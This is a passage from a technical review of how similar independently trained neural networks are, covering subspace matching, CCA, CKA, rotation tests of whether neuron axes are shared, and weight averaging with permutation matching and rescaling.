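The algorithm starts with every unit in both layers. It removes each unit of the first layer that the remaining units of the second cannot reproduce within ε, then does the same to the second layer, and repeats until a full pass removes nothing. Removing a unit can shrink its layer's span, which may lead to removals in the other layer. The algorithm never removes a member of the maximum match, because the members in the other layer can always reproduce it. The units left at the end form a match that contains the maximum match, so they must be the maximum match.

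Suppose e₁ to e₅ are five uncorrelated patterns of response, each with mean zero and length 1, and two networks have these units:

| Network A | Network B |
|---|---|
| a₁ = e₁ | b₁ = e₁ + e₂ |
| a₂ = e₂ | b₂ = e₁ + e₃ |
| a₃ = e₃ | b₃ = e₄ |
| a₄ = e₅ | b₄ = e₅ |

With ε = 0.5, a₄ stays because B contains an exact copy of it. The closest approximation to a₁ in the span of B is (b₁ + b₂)/3, which has an error of 0.58. The smallest errors for a₂ and a₃ are also 0.58, so the algorithm removes all three. With only a₄ left in A, it then removes b₁, b₂ and b₃, even though the full layer A could reproduce b₁ and b₂ exactly. The maximum match pairs a₄ with b₄, and the score is 2/8 = 0.25.

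With ε = 0.6, the algorithm removes only b₃, and the score rises to 7/8 = 0.88. There are now two simple matches: a₄ with b₄, and the group a₁, a₂, a₃ with the group b₁, b₂. Because a small change in ε can change the score this much, a match score is hard to interpret unless ε is also given. Wang and colleagues report their scores across a range of ε values.

### Low scores in most convolutional layers

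Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and VGG16 on ImageNet. They trained five networks of each design from different seeds and averaged the score over all pairs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 91.1% for VGG11 to 95.3% for ResNet34. The activation vectors contained post-ReLU responses to the validation images, and in convolutional layers they sampled positions at random. Scores varied little between pairs, so the results do not depend on one unusual pair of seeds.

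| Part of the network | Maximum match | Small simple matches |
|---|---|---|
| Near the input | Relatively high | Few |
| Most convolutional layers | Very low, and almost zero in deep networks | Not analysed |
| Near the output | Sometimes high, but not for VGG16 on ImageNet | Very few |

The low scores surprised Wang and colleagues, who had expected convolutional layers to learn similar patterns. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions from the higher scores at the two ends. Two accurate networks must produce similar outputs, so their layers just before the output must be similar too. Near the input, the layers have few dimensions to differ in. VGG's first layer, for example, applies 3 × 3 filters to three colour values, so each unit takes a weighted sum of 27 numbers. Before the ReLU, almost any two sets of 64 such filters have the same span, trained or untrained. Wang and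 colleagues found some similarity between untrained networks, but they attribute it to the initial weights coming from the same distribution.

Near the output, some pairs of layers match well overall but contain very few small simple matches. These layers are the best evidence in the experiment for a shared subspace without shared neurons, although a few small simple matches do appear in fully connected layers. The sizes are estimates because the number of simple matches can grow exponentially with the number of units when ε is above zero, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. For each unit, they tried deleting the others one at a time and kept each deletion that left the unit in the maximum match of the remaining units.

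Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks learn different representations or subspace matching is a poor measure. Johnson (2019) argues for the second explanation in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, on the grounds that networks with identical outputs can have hidden layers that don't match. The note's numerical example is wrong, because for the input (1, 1) one of its networks outputs (0, 0) and the other outputs (1, 1).

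The point itself is right, though, as a simpler example shows. For x between −1 and 1, one network can output x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and another as ReLU(x + 1) − 1. The first network's units can reproduce the second's only unit, up to a constant. But that unit is a straight line in x, so it cannot reproduce the bend in ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x). If x is spread evenly and we subtract the means, the best fit to either unit misses by 0.45 of the length of that unit's activation vector. If ε is below 0.45, the algorithm removes both of the first network's units and then the second's only unit. The match is empty, although x is a weighted sum of either network's units plus a constant.

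Johnson also argues that unmatched subspaces may still be isomorphic, meaning they have the same algebraic structure, and that we should then perhaps treat the representations as identical. This is much less convincing, because any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic. By this standard, a ten-dimensional code for faces would be the same as a ten-dimensional code for textures.

### Measures that average or weight directions

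Around the same time, other researchers were comparing layers with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method. CCA finds the weighted sum of one layer's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The resulting correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … ≥ ρ_c, where c is the size of the smaller layer, depend only on the two spans.

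Raghu and colleagues introduced a version called singular vector CCA, or SVCCA. It first drops low-variance directions from each layer, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then takes the plain average:

SVCCA = (1/c) Σ ρᵢ,

where c now counts the directions kept in the smaller set. They compared two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, then restricted a layer's output to the top directions from the comparison. With 25 directions, a fully connected layer of 512 units kept nearly all its accuracy. Restricting the output to 25 individual units did much worse. These directions were also spread over many units: keeping 100 units, chosen to fit the top 20 directions, could not preserve the accuracy that the 20 directions gave. So a small subspace found by comparing two seeds can carry most of what a layer needs for the task, even if much of the rest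 of the layer differs. The layer was close to the output, however, where some agreement is unavoidable.

A plain average treats every direction as equally important. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give evidence that this is a mistake. They compared layers during training with their final state and found that many directions kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, while the directions that settled early remained stable. They inferred that the unstable ones were mostly noise. Their projection-weighted CCA therefore gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's responses:

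PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|,

where hᵢ is the i-th aligned direction in one layer, zⱼ is the activation vector of that layer's j-th unit, and the weights sum to 1.

Even with this weighting, Morcos and colleagues found that the later layers of CIFAR-10 networks differed considerably between seeds, which partly agrees with Wang and colleagues. The amount of difference depended on the training. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, differed from one another about as much as they differed from networks trained on the true labels. Wider networks were more alike than narrow ones. More accurate networks were also more similar, with a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and the distance between representations across pairs of networks.

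The third measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Its linear form is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y are the two response tables with centred columns and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator comes out the same whether one compares every pair of units across the networks or compares which inputs each network treats as similar. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA reliably identifies corresponding layers in networks with different seeds, where earlier measures fail.

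CKA does not measure shared span, however. Rotation leaves it unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. In the earlier two-unit example, networks A and C have identical spans, yet their CKA is 0.82. Kornblith and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage, since gradient descent also depends on the scale of directions, and the highest-variance directions tend to be similar across seeds.

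### Why the scores disagree

Because subspace matching counts units and CCA counts directions, one missing direction can lower the match score much more than it lowers CCA's average correlation. In the four-unit example above, the two spans share three of their four dimensions, and the canonical correlations are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75. The match score at ε = 0.5 is 0.25, because a₁, a₂ and a₃ each contain too much of the one direction of A that B lacks to count as matched.

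Weighting by variance can widen the gap much further. Suppose two layers have 100 units each. Half the variance of every unit comes from one signal common to both networks, and the other half is private to that unit and uncorrelated with everything else. With plenty of inputs, the measures give roughly these scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Maximum match at ε = 0.5 | 0 |
| Average canonical correlation | 0.01 |
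| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.11 |
| Variance explained by linear regression | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.97 |

The layers share one dimension out of 100. SVCCA's 99% variance cutoff barely changes the average correlation, because the unshared directions together carry about half of the variance. In CKA, a direction's influence grows with the square of its variance. The shared direction has about 100 times the variance of any other, so it almost entirely determines the score. The best linear prediction of any unit leaves an error 0.71 times as long as the unit's activation vector, so no unit passes at ε = 0.5.

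Real layers are less extreme, but a few large shared directions and many small unshared ones would be consistent with both the similar high-variance directions that Kornblith and colleagues found and the low match scores. Raghu and colleagues' 25 directions suggest that a network can lose many of the small directions without much harm. If so, subspace matching gives low scores for differences that hardly affect accuracy. But it is still the right test of whether the full spans are the same, which a high CKA doesn't establish.

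Morcos and colleagues also averaged each channel over all positions in an image before comparing networks, while Wang and colleagues kept the positions separate. Averaging discards differences in where a channel responds, which may make networks look more alike.

### When a linear fit proves little

If a layer contains n units whose responses to n inputs are linearly independent, a linear map from that layer can fit any list of n responses exactly, including random noise. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps must give all such layers the same score, so it cannot distinguish a trained one from a random one.

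The problem begins well before the number of units reaches the number of inputs. The best linear fit from p unrelated units to a target unit still explains about p/n of the target's variance on the n inputs used for fitting. With 512 units and 1,000 inputs, that is about half. Wang and colleagues' convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 had at most 512 units, and there were 10,000 validation images, so chance would account for at most about 5%. This error also raises match scores, so it can't explain why theirs were low.

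Testing the fit on new inputs removes most of the spurious agreement, but a good prediction may still not identify the right representation. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tests this with data on which of three objects people pick as the odd one out. The study fits a linear transformation to each model and checks whether the best-fitting model is the one that generated the simulated data. Even with millions of simulated trials, the best-fitting model was the right one less than 80% of the time.

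A looser map can be better than a stricter one at telling representations apart. In *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2024) compared soft matching with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. For each method, they measured how much more similar a layer was to the same layer in networks with other seeds than to different layers. Ridge regression separated the layers better, because soft matching often gave low scores even to the same layer in two networks. A linear fit can therefore be good evidence that two layers correspond, if it is made with plenty of inputs, tested on held-out data and compared with fits to other layers.

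### Before and after the nonlinearity

Wang and colleagues mostly measured responses after the ReLU. Linear maps between networks trained from different seeds worked better before the activation function than after it in the AlexNet variants of Thobani and colleagues. The fits used 10,000 response patterns, 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. The score was the median share of variance explained across a layer's units, averaged over both directions and all pairs of networks.

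The effect does not depend on those networks' smooth activation function or added noise. Sagastuy-Brena, Thobani and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling inter-animal variability*, had already found it in AlexNet-style networks with ordinary ReLUs. They fitted maps on 8,000 images and averaged the results over six pairs of networks and ten splits of the data. Ridge regression predicted responses much better before the ReLU than after it. After the ReLU, ridge regression did slightly worse than a two-step map, which first predicted whether a unit would be zero and then fitted a linear map to the nonzero responses.

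Thobani and colleagues call the pattern "zippering" because the networks' responses diverge at each activation function and converge again at the next layer's weighted sums. Those sums are linear functions of the diverged responses, so they can agree across seeds only if each network's weights draw mainly on what the two networks share and largely cancel or ignore the rest. Yamins and Nayebi interpret this as the network moving unneeded information into directions specific to each seed. Low match scores after the ReLU may therefore partly reflect directions that the next layer barely uses.

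The fits before the ReLU may also be better simply because responses there vary along fewer important directions. Low-dimensional layers are easier to match, as Wang and colleagues noted of layers near the input. Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues found that ridge regression's accuracy began to level off at about 200 images and 100 units before the ReLU, compared with 500 of each after it, which suggests such a difference in dimension. A high average share of variance explained is also a weaker result than a match in which every unit meets the error limit ε. A unit with 90% of its variance explained would still fail at ε = 0.3, because the remaining error is 0.32 times the length of its response vector.

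The evidence for shared subspaces is therefore stronger before the nonlinearity than after it, but a good linear fit does not establish whether the networks also share individual neurons.

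## Rotating one network to test whether its axes are shared

Linear and Procrustes scores can't show whether two networks share neurons, because rotating the units' axes doesn't change the scores. Khosla and Williams therefore randomly rotate one network's responses, which changes every unit but preserves the span and the geometry, and check whether the units still match the other network's units as well as before. In convolutional image classifiers the match usually gets worse, so the axes of two networks trained from different seeds agree more than expected by chance. It is harder to tell how much of that agreement comes from neurons with real counterparts.

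### What each hypothesis predicts

Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, rotating one network only replaces one random orientation with another, so the permutation score should stay about the same. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, the rotation breaks matches between the two networks' units by mixing each rotated unit with others in its layer, so the score should fall. Khosla and Williams summarize these positions as "geometry is all you need" and "tuning matters".

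Suppose two layers contain the same 512 uncorrelated units, all with equal variance, so their permutation score is 1. After we rotate one layer by a random matrix Q, the correlation between any two units across the layers is an entry of Q, typically about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04 in size. Choosing the best pairing favors the larger entries, but the score is still only about 0.13. If one layer had started as a random rotation of the other, the score would have been about 0.13 both before and after we rotated it.

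Researchers had rotated single networks before, to test whether individual units are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as single units, but *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) found that fewer units lined up with labelled visual concepts after a rotation. Neither result is direct evidence about whether independently trained networks share units, because a unit can be easy to interpret in one network and have no counterpart in another.

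The 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, a trained image classifier, include many clear edge detectors. When Khosla and Williams rotated the filters at random, hardly any edge detectors remained, although the rotated filters carry the same information before the nonlinearity.

### Matching as a transport problem

Khosla and Williams derive soft matching, which extends the permutation score to layers of unequal size, by treating matching as a shipping problem.

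Let xᵢ and yⱼ be the activation vectors of units in two layers with N units each. One-to-one matching minimises

Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where Pᵢⱼ is 1 for each pair in the matching and 0 otherwise. Now picture each xᵢ as a warehouse that holds one tonne of goods and each yⱼ as a warehouse that needs one tonne. The cost of shipping a tonne from xᵢ to yⱼ is the squared distance between them. If warehouses may split their shipments, P can be any table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1.

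The total cost is linear in the entries of P, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of allowed plans. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, these corners are exactly the permutation matrices. When the layers are the same size, splitting therefore never lowers the cost, and the shipping problem has the same solution as one-to-one matching.

The shipping problem also works for layers of unequal size. With Nₓ units in one layer and Nᵧ in the other, each sender holds 1/Nₓ of a tonne and each receiver needs 1/Nᵧ. The soft matching distance is the square root of the lowest possible cost, which mathematicians know as the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of units. If every activation vector has mean zero and length 1, then ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² = 2 − 2rᵢⱼ, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the units. The cheapest plan is then also the plan that maximises

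s = Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ,

and this maximum is the soft matching score.

Take a layer with two units and a layer with three, with these correlations:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Each x unit holds 1/2 and each y unit must receive 1/3. The best plan sends 1/3 from x₁ to y₁, 1/3 from x₂ to y₃, and the remaining 1/6 from each x unit to y₂. The score is 0.9/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.6/6 + 0.9/3 = 0.8.

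The two unrelated three-unit networks described earlier, X and Y, both get a semi-matching score of 1 against a six-unit network Z that contains all their units. The score also depends on which network's units are being matched. Matching Z's units to X's gives 0.5, because only three of Z's six units have a copy in X.

In soft matching, each unit of X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z has a weight of only 1/6. The other half of the X unit's weight must be matched to unrelated units, so the score is 0.5 in both directions. The distances are 1 from X to Z, 1 from Z to Y and 1.41 from X to Y. Soft matching distances always satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third network is never shorter than going directly. Two networks that are both very close to a third must therefore be fairly close to each other.

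### Turning the axes gradually

Khosla and Williams rotate one network in small steps. A rotation in many dimensions consists of separate turns in perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. Multiplying all the angles by α gives a partial rotation Qᵅ, which leaves the units unchanged at α = 0 and applies the full random rotation Q at α = 1. They plot the soft matching score between XQᵅ and Y against α, which should give a flat line if the arbitrary basis hypothesis is correct.

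The score fell steadily in all three of their comparisons, in both early and late convolutional layers. One compared two copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs from different random seeds. Another compared ResNet20 with VGG16, which has a different design, and the last compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Khosla and Williams conclude that the networks converge on similar, though "obviously not identical", bases.

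The steady decline adds little evidence beyond the difference between the two ends of the curve, since a partly rotated unit is still partly the original. The comparison across designs adds more, because ResNet20 and VGG16 differ in depth and in how their layers connect, so quirks of a single design can't explain why their axes agree. The comparison across datasets is a weaker test, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of small colour photographs of everyday objects and animals.

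### Four convolutional designs, layer by layer

Kapoor and colleagues applied the rotation test to larger networks, as part of a broader study of how similar networks trained from different seeds become. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100. The two networks in each pair differed only in their seed.

Before one network was rotated, the linear score was highest in every design, with the Procrustes score close behind and the permutation score clearly lower. A rotation or reflection therefore aligns two seeds almost as well as a linear map that can also stretch individual directions, while reordering the units achieves only part of that alignment. All three scores declined with depth.

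A random rotation then lowered the permutation score in nearly every layer. Kapoor and colleagues report reductions of 10% to 202% across ResNet18's layers. A positive score can't fall by more than 100% without turning negative, so they seem to have divided the difference by the rotated score. The last two columns below show their figures converted to a share of the original score.

| Network | Score before rotation (ImageNet) | Score after rotation (ImageNet) | Fall per layer (ImageNet) | Fall per layer (CIFAR-100) |
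|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 | 9% to 67% | 6% to 34% |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 | 3% to 64% | 3% rise to 26% fall |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 | 18% to 45% | 5% to 39% |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 | 30% to 47% | 2% to 26% |

Each range runs from the lowest layer score to the highest, and the layer that scores highest before rotation may not score highest afterward. Subtracting one range from the other therefore does not give the drop in any particular layer.

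Rotation lowers the score substantially in some ImageNet layers. The score falls by two thirds in the most affected ResNet18 layer, so that layer's original axes match the other seed's about three times as well as random axes do. In other layers the rotation makes almost no difference, and in at least one ResNet50 layer on CIFAR-100 it slightly raises the score. Kapoor and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between random rotations or between pairs of seeds, so changes of 2% or 3% in either direction may be noise.

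The rotated scores are also surprisingly high. After a random rotation, uncorrelated units would score below 0.3 even in a layer with only 64 units, but every ImageNet network has a layer that scores at least 0.56. Real units are correlated, and a few strong directions can account for much of a layer's variance. Most rotated units then carry some of the same strong signals, so they resemble units in the other network without being copies of them. In such a layer, even a permutation score of 0.7 comes mostly from shared geometry.

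The rotation test supports the claim that the original axes usually match better than random ones. Kapoor and colleagues go further and describe the permutation scores as evidence of a "strong one-to-one correspondence between individual neurons", which overstates the match in many layers. A pair of units that correlates at 0.72 shares about half its variance, but a pair that correlates at 0.20 shares only 4%.

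The effect also appears in networks trained without labels. Kapoor and colleagues trained two ResNet50 networks with Momentum Contrast, a self-supervised method in which a network learns to recognise altered versions of the same image. Rotating one of them reduced the average permutation score by 14.87%. The same test on vision transformers showed no clear change.

### When the agreement appears

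Two networks of the same design might match only because random weights drawn from the same distribution produce similar layers. Kapoor and colleagues checked this by comparing untrained networks, which scored lower than trained ones on all three measures. Training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half. The similarity of the earliest layers barely changed and sometimes fell slightly, probably because these layers compute a nearly linear function of the image even before training.

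Brown and colleagues mostly found the opposite for matched units. The two studies used different networks and procedures, so whether training makes units match better may depend on the design, the layer and how the match is measured.

Most of the increase in the Procrustes score happened within the first epoch, a single pass through the training images, but accuracy kept improving for many more. The self-supervised networks followed the same pattern. Kapoor and colleagues also compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one, to check whether the early agreement only reflected temporary states that networks pass through at the same stage of training. Again, most of the agreement was present after one epoch.

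Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the shared images, the architecture and the early course of training drive convergence more than the final solution to the task does. This counts against the idea that networks become alike because a hard task leaves few good solutions. But one epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.3 million labelled images, from which the networks can learn much of what is useful for the task. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish when within the epoch the agreement appears, and that their measures may miss later changes.

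The Procrustes score also does not depend on the choice of axes, so this finding shows when the networks' geometry converges, but not when their individual neurons do, which could be at a different time. In language models, de Varda and colleagues found that the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones grew most in the later part of training.

The agreement also depends on the images used to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The networks' early layers remained about as similar to each other as on ordinary photographs, but their deeper layers became less similar, especially on the sets the networks classified poorly. Two deep units that match on ordinary photographs may therefore respond differently to a sketch.

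### Why a ReLU might fix the axes

Khosla and Williams suggest that networks may converge on similar axes because of the unit-by-unit nonlinearity. Kapoor and colleagues turn this idea into a short argument. Suppose one network's responses after the ReLU are x, and another's are y = Qx for some orthogonal matrix Q. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so Q must turn every non-negative x into a non-negative y, which is possible only if Q has no negative entries. The rows of an orthogonal matrix are perpendicular, and two non-negative rows can be perpendicular only if they never have a nonzero entry in the same column. Each column therefore contains a single 1, and Q is a permutation.

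The argument is valid but rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that Q must keep every non-negative x non-negative, whereas a real layer produces only some of these vectors. For example, if the responses of two units always lay within 30 degrees of the diagonal where they are equal, we could rotate them by 15 degrees in either direction without making either negative. The second is that the two layers are exact rotations of each other, but the Procrustes scores of real networks show that they are not.

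Experiments with known features suggest that non-negativity favours certain axes but doesn't guarantee that training finds them. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) trained small encoders on data generated from five hidden variables, all non-negative and usually close to zero. With a ReLU on the output, weighted sums of the units recovered the hidden variables well. However, individual units could be slow to align with the variables, and how well they aligned depended heavily on the initial weights. Two such encoders could therefore span the same subspace long before their individual units match.

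In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether shared axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and added a term to the training objective that pulled one layer towards the corresponding layer of a reference network, or pushed it away. For every layer they tried, networks that were pulled towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the difference was larger for deeper layers.

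The result from Srivastava and colleagues is weaker evidence about axes than it appears, because they measured agreement with soft matching, which reflects the geometry of a layer as well as its axes. A network's score can fall because its units are rotated or because it discards information useful to the reference network. Losing that information would reduce accuracy whether or not axes matter. A cleaner experiment would hold the geometry fixed and change only the axes.

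Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes across individual brains, across artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes have advantages, such as requiring fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage.

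Some of the brain evidence comes from scans, in which each "unit" is a small block of tissue containing many thousands of neurons. Kapoor and colleagues used scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 photographs and found that soft matching scored almost as high as Procrustes alignment. The gap between the two scores is much larger in artificial networks. The blocks of tissue in different people therefore seem to share axes more closely than the units of two artificial networks do, but this does not establish that single neurons match.

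### Other reasons the score can fall

A fall in similarity after rotation rules out that the two sets of axes are randomly oriented relative to each other. It doesn't prove that individual units have counterparts, because a signal that affects all units in the same direction can also cause a fall.

Suppose each network has 100 units, and each unit's response is the sum of a signal shared by all units in both networks and its own independent noise, with the same variance as the signal. The signal might be image contrast, which could raise the responses of most units in a ReLU layer. Every unit in one network then correlates at 0.5 with every unit in the other. All pairings are equally good, so no unit has a counterpart, but the permutation score is still 0.5.

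After a random rotation, about half of one network's units respond negatively to the signal. Their correlations with the other network's units become negative and cancel the positive ones, so the score falls to about zero. The result depends heavily on the matching rule:

| Matching rule | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, with signed correlations | 0.50 | about 0 |
| One-to-one, ignoring signs | 0.50 | about 0.37 |
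| Semi-matching, each unit of the unrotated network choosing its best match | 0.50 | about 0.66 |

Semi-matching gives the opposite result because a few rotated units happen to follow the common signal very closely, and it can pair every unit in the other network with one of them. De Varda and colleagues had a problem of this kind when they compared a large language model with brain scans. They found that all units in the model's late layers followed a shared direction with the same sign, which put the original axes at a disadvantage against rotated ones under signed semi-matching. They therefore matched on the absolute size of correlations instead.

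The extreme case would have reduced the rotated score to nearly zero, so the scores of 0.56 and above show that it does not hold in every convolutional layer. A milder version could still explain part of the drop in other layers. Neither Khosla and Williams nor Kapoor and colleagues separate this effect from matching between individual units.

One control would be to use only rotations that preserve the sum of all the units' responses. In the example above, the score would then stay at 0.50, and a fall in a real network would be better evidence that particular units match. Another control would be to rotate untrained ReLU networks, whose responses are also non-negative but reflect no learning. Kapoor and colleagues compared untrained networks but did not rotate them.

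Even a genuine fall in the score after rotation does not show how close the original axes are to a perfect match. De Varda and colleagues add an upper limit by searching for the rotation that makes one system's units match the other's as closely as possible. If two networks fully shared their axes, no rotation could improve on the original ones. According to their summary of work by Khosla and colleagues, convolutional networks come much closer to this limit than language models do. In the audit of the four convolutional designs, the Procrustes score serves as a similar limit and stays clearly above the permutation score.

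An average also hides how the agreement is distributed. A layer of 100 uncorrelated units might have 20 with exact copies in the other network and 80 that share only a span. Its permutation score would be about 0.4. A layer in which every unit had a single counterpart with a correlation of 0.4 would get the same score. Both scores would fall after a rotation, although only the first pair of networks shares any neurons exactly. Distinguishing the two cases requires the correlation of every matched pair, which Li and colleagues examined in 2015, rather than a single score per layer.

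## Changing trained networks: rotation with retraining, weight averaging and stitching

Comparing recorded responses shows how alike two networks' units are, but not whether a network depends on its own axes or could run on another network's units. Researchers test this by altering trained networks and measuring how much accuracy remains. They rotate a layer, average the weights of two networks, or join half of one network to half of another. Averaging and joining can both succeed when individual units match poorly, so their success is weaker evidence for shared neurons than it had seemed.

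### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

Brown and colleagues started with Myrtle-CNN, a small convolutional classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the first layer's responses by a random orthogonal matrix before the nonlinearity, froze the rotated layer, and retrained all the later layers on the same images. They then did the same with the second layer and continued through the network.

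Without a nonlinearity, the next layer could undo each rotation exactly. In the real network, retraining could not compensate for the rotations, and the error grew as the rotations extended to deeper layers. Rotating and freezing just one layer also raised the error, and the increase was larger for deeper layers.

For comparison, they froze early layers at random weights and trained only the rest. The error rose about as much as it had with rotated trained layers, so the later layers got little more from those than from untrained ones. Rotating an untrained layer's Gaussian weights only produces another equally likely set, so such a layer has no special axes. Most of what training had added to the early layers therefore seems to have depended on their axes.

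This is good evidence that the basis is privileged, at least in this network. It doesn't show whether networks trained from two different seeds share that basis, because a random rotation almost never produces another good set of axes, even if many exist.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

We can compare two networks by averaging their weights and testing whether the resulting network still works. It usually doesn't if the units are in different orders. For example, the two-unit network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has incoming weights 1 and −1, and a copy with its units swapped has −1 and 1. Averaging the two gives incoming weights of 0, so the resulting network outputs zero for every x. If we reorder the copy's units to match the original before averaging, the average is the original network.

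Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that unit order is the main obstacle for real networks too. On their view, if two networks are wide enough, some reordering of one network's units will almost always allow the two to be averaged without loss. The usual test follows the straight line between the two sets of weights,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂,

and measures the barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two original losses. Two networks with a barrier near zero have linear mode connectivity.

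Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three ways of finding a good order for the units. The first matches the units' responses, as Li and colleagues did in 2015. The second matches their incoming and outgoing weights without using any data. It improves one layer's order at a time while holding the others fixed, because finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable. The third searches for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss, which works best but takes far more computation.

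Ainsworth and colleagues used these methods to average two very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with no barrier. This seemed to be evidence of matching neurons, because if unit 5 does nearly the same job in both networks, a unit with the average of their weights should do that job too. They motivate response matching with the intuition that two models must learn similar features to perform the same task.

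Their other results were less favourable. Matching cut the barrier by 67% on ImageNet but did not remove it, and a barrier also remained for networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10. They also constructed solutions, unlike those that ordinary training finds, for which no reordering gives a low barrier. These results do not disprove the conjecture, since ResNet50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible orderings and a search may miss the right one. But they suspected that permutations were only part of the answer, and that other linear relationships also connect the layers of trained networks.

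### Mergers that work with poorly matched units

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, explained why many mergers failed even after matching, and in doing so gave a measure of how loose the matches were. Suppose two matched first-layer units have equal variance and a correlation of ρ before the nonlinearity. The averaged network's unit responds with the mean of the two, and its variance is

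(1 + ρ)/2

times that of either original. They found that matched units typically correlate at about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. The loss compounds with depth. By the last layer of a merged 35-layer network, the units responded almost identically to every image.

To fix this, Jordan and colleagues rescale and shift each unit of the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of the two originals. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the halfway point from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from below 1% to 56.5%, which is 20 percentage points short of the originals. A version twice as wide fell 13 points short. Jordan and colleagues also point out that the ResNets in *Git Re-Basin* used layer normalisation, which rescales responses for each input and so partly prevents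 the problem.

Two units with a correlation of 0.4 share 16% of their variance. If merging can work nearly perfectly at that correlation, a low barrier is poor evidence that the networks contain the same neurons.

Brown and colleagues tested whether wide networks merge well because their neurons match better. They widened ResNet20 in steps, up to 32 times its normal width. If better matching were the reason, the average correlation between matched units should rise as the barrier falls. The barrier did fall, but the correlation stayed nearly flat and well below 1. They accept that infinitely wide networks would share a basis, because the randomness of initialisation averages out, but the networks they trained were far from that limit.

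They attribute much of the improvement to robustness to noise, since a wide network can still work when the other network's weights act as noise. To check this, they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. The loss of accuracy again shrank with width, even though a random network has learned nothing that could match. They also found that the barrier between two trained networks fell with width without any matching of units, provided they recomputed the statistics that batch normalisation uses to rescale each unit.

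A simple calculation shows how sums over many units can agree when the units themselves don't. Suppose n units of one network all carry the same signal, and n units of another each correlate with it at 0.4, with independent noise making up the rest. The correlation between the two networks' sums is

0.4√n / √(0.16n + 0.84).

This gives 0.87 for 16 units, the number of channels in ResNet20's first layer, and 0.995 for 512 units, the number at 32 times the width. The correlation between individual units is 0.4 in both cases. Real units do not all carry the same signal, but the next layer uses only weighted sums of their outputs, so redundancy can help it in the same way.

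In *Mode Combinability*, Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023) tested how much particular pairings matter. They matched wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, then deliberately mispaired the worst-matched units of one layer before merging. In four of the layers, they could mispair every unit and the merged network still performed well. In the others, accuracy declined only mildly until they had mispaired about half the units.

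Matching neurons still helps. In ResNet18, VGG11 and ResNet50 at ordinary widths, Jordan and colleagues needed both matching and rescaling to get good accuracy after averaging two networks' weights. The matched neurons therefore have something in common that matters for averaging, even though most of their variance is not shared.

### Wide networks that merge without any matching

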